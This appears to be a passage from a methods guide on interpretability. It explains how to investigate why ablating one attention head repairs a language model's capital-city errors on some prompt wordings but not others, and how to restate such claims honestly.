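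A fix based on a false explanation can still repair source cases where the wrong answer scored only slightly higher than the right one. It may also supply the right answer without repairing anything, as Sandoval's repair of a single pair of decimals may have done. To test the explanation, the team could check whether prompts fail more often when head B pushes harder against the right answer, and whether strengthening head B causes the error. If neither happens, the explanation is probably false.

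### Looking inside the unrepaired cases

The table lists what a team should expect to see on the unrepaired cases and what to try next.

| Possible reason | What happens inside the model | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Head B fits the template | Head B is active on the source wording even when the model answers correctly, but not on the rewordings | Locate the cause again using failing prompts in many wordings |
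| Several causes | Head B is inactive, and other components push towards the same wrong answer | Group the cases by which components matter, then derive and test a fix for each group |
| Compensation | Head B is active before the fix, and other components push harder towards the wrong answer after it | Remove those components too, or hold them at their earlier values |
| Weak or crude intervention | The wrong answer's lead shrinks but remains, or the model starts giving unrelated answers | Vary the strength, and compare zero, average and values from a working run |
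| Class too wide | Head B is inactive, and the model fails at a different step or makes a different kind of mistake | Redraw the class without using the repair results, then test new cases |
| False explanation | Head B's strength doesn't predict which prompts fail | Find prompts on which a rival explanation predicts a different result |

In the invented case, the fix fails on 80 of the 100 rewordings. If head B is active in 70 of those 80, the team should suspect compensation or a weak intervention. If it is active in only five, a second cause is more likely, although the explanation based on head B might apply only to the template, or the class might be too broad.

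If head B was active in all 20 repaired rewordings and in five of the unrepaired cases, the fix worked in 20 of the 25 cases where head B was active, or 80%. That is close to the 90% on the source cases, so the explanation does well wherever its mechanism operates. If head B was instead active in 70 of the unrepaired cases, the fix worked in only 20 of 90, or 22%.

The team should define "active" beforehand, for example as adding at least 1 to the wrong city's logit. With the "how many" wording, Llama's layer 26 MLP still pushed towards the wrong count, by 1.06 compared with 1.75 for the original wording, but this wasn't enough to change the leading number. Whether the mechanism was active on that prompt therefore depends on the definition.

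If head B is active in most of the unrepaired cases, the next step is to compare the margin of the right answer over the wrong one with the margin that the fix should have produced. Suppose head B pushes towards the wrong city by 3 in each of these cases:

| Margin before | Fix | Expected margin | Actual margin | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Remove head B | +1 | −1.1 | Compensation |
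| −2 | Halve head B | −0.5 | −0.5 | Fix too weak |
| −4 | Remove head B | −1 | −1 | Another cause adds to the error |

A margin well below the expected one suggests that other parts of the model are compensating for the fix. If the margin changes as expected but the answer is still wrong, a stronger fix may help, unless the fix has already removed head B completely. In that case, something else must also contribute to the wrong answer.

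### Restating the claim

If removing head B fixes only a narrow set of cases, the team can no longer say without qualification that head B makes the model confuse capitals with best-known cities. An honest report would include the failures and separate measurements from guesses, for example: "Removing head B repairs 90% of the errors on prompts that begin with 'The capital of', but only 20% on other wordings. Head B is active in a quarter of those errors, and we don't know what causes the rest."

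The team could go further and claim that the fix works whenever head B adds at least 1 to the wrong city's logit. This rule is useful because anyone can measure head B's contribution to that logit on a new prompt, predict whether the fix will work, and then try it. But the team found the rule in results it already had, so it still needs to be tested on new cases.

Wu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for circuits, defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. They also propose using the overlap between the circuits for different templates to estimate how far an intervention will generalize.

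Limiting an explanation to certain prompts makes it untestable if the limit depends on whether the fix works. The claim "Head B causes the error on prompts where removing it helps" can't be wrong, because it excludes every prompt where removing the head doesn't help. Exceptions based on a prompt's wording can have the same effect if the team keeps adding them. The team might exclude questions, then long prompts, then prompts about countries in Asia, until only the repaired cases remain.

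Such exceptions are easy to find by chance if the team checks enough features of the prompts. An exception is more credible if it follows from the mechanism and predicts something new. For example, if head B reads the country's name from the word "of", the team could predict, before trying either prompt, that the fix will fail on "Turkey's capital is" and work on "The chief city of government of Turkey is".

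### Fixes that repair too much

A fix can also repair more than the explanation predicts. If removing head B improved the model's arithmetic as much as its answers about capitals, the team should doubt its explanation, because it gives no reason for arithmetic to change. Perhaps head B adds noise to many kinds of answer, or removing almost any head would have helped. Removing a different head as a placebo can test the second possibility.

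The same problem can occur within the error class. Suppose head B was inactive in 15 of the 20 rewordings that the fix repaired. Removing a component that contributes almost nothing shouldn't correct an answer, so those 15 repairs would count against the explanation, even though they raise the repair rate. The replacement value may have caused them, especially if the team used an average, which can add a contribution that the head wasn't making.

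Li and Subramani found that intervening on whole attention heads and MLP blocks often has broad effects. So if intervening on a large component changes the predicted errors, that is only weak evidence of what the component does, unless other errors change less.

A fix's unexpected effects sometimes lead to a better explanation. Some attention heads make GPT-2 answer "Apple" after a prompt that says "iPhone was developed by Google". *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these heads suppress copying in general, not just false claims, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. If so, strengthening them should make the model less likely to repeat "Apple" after a prompt that says "iPhone was developed by Apple", whereas strengthening heads that suppressed only false claims would not affect that answer.
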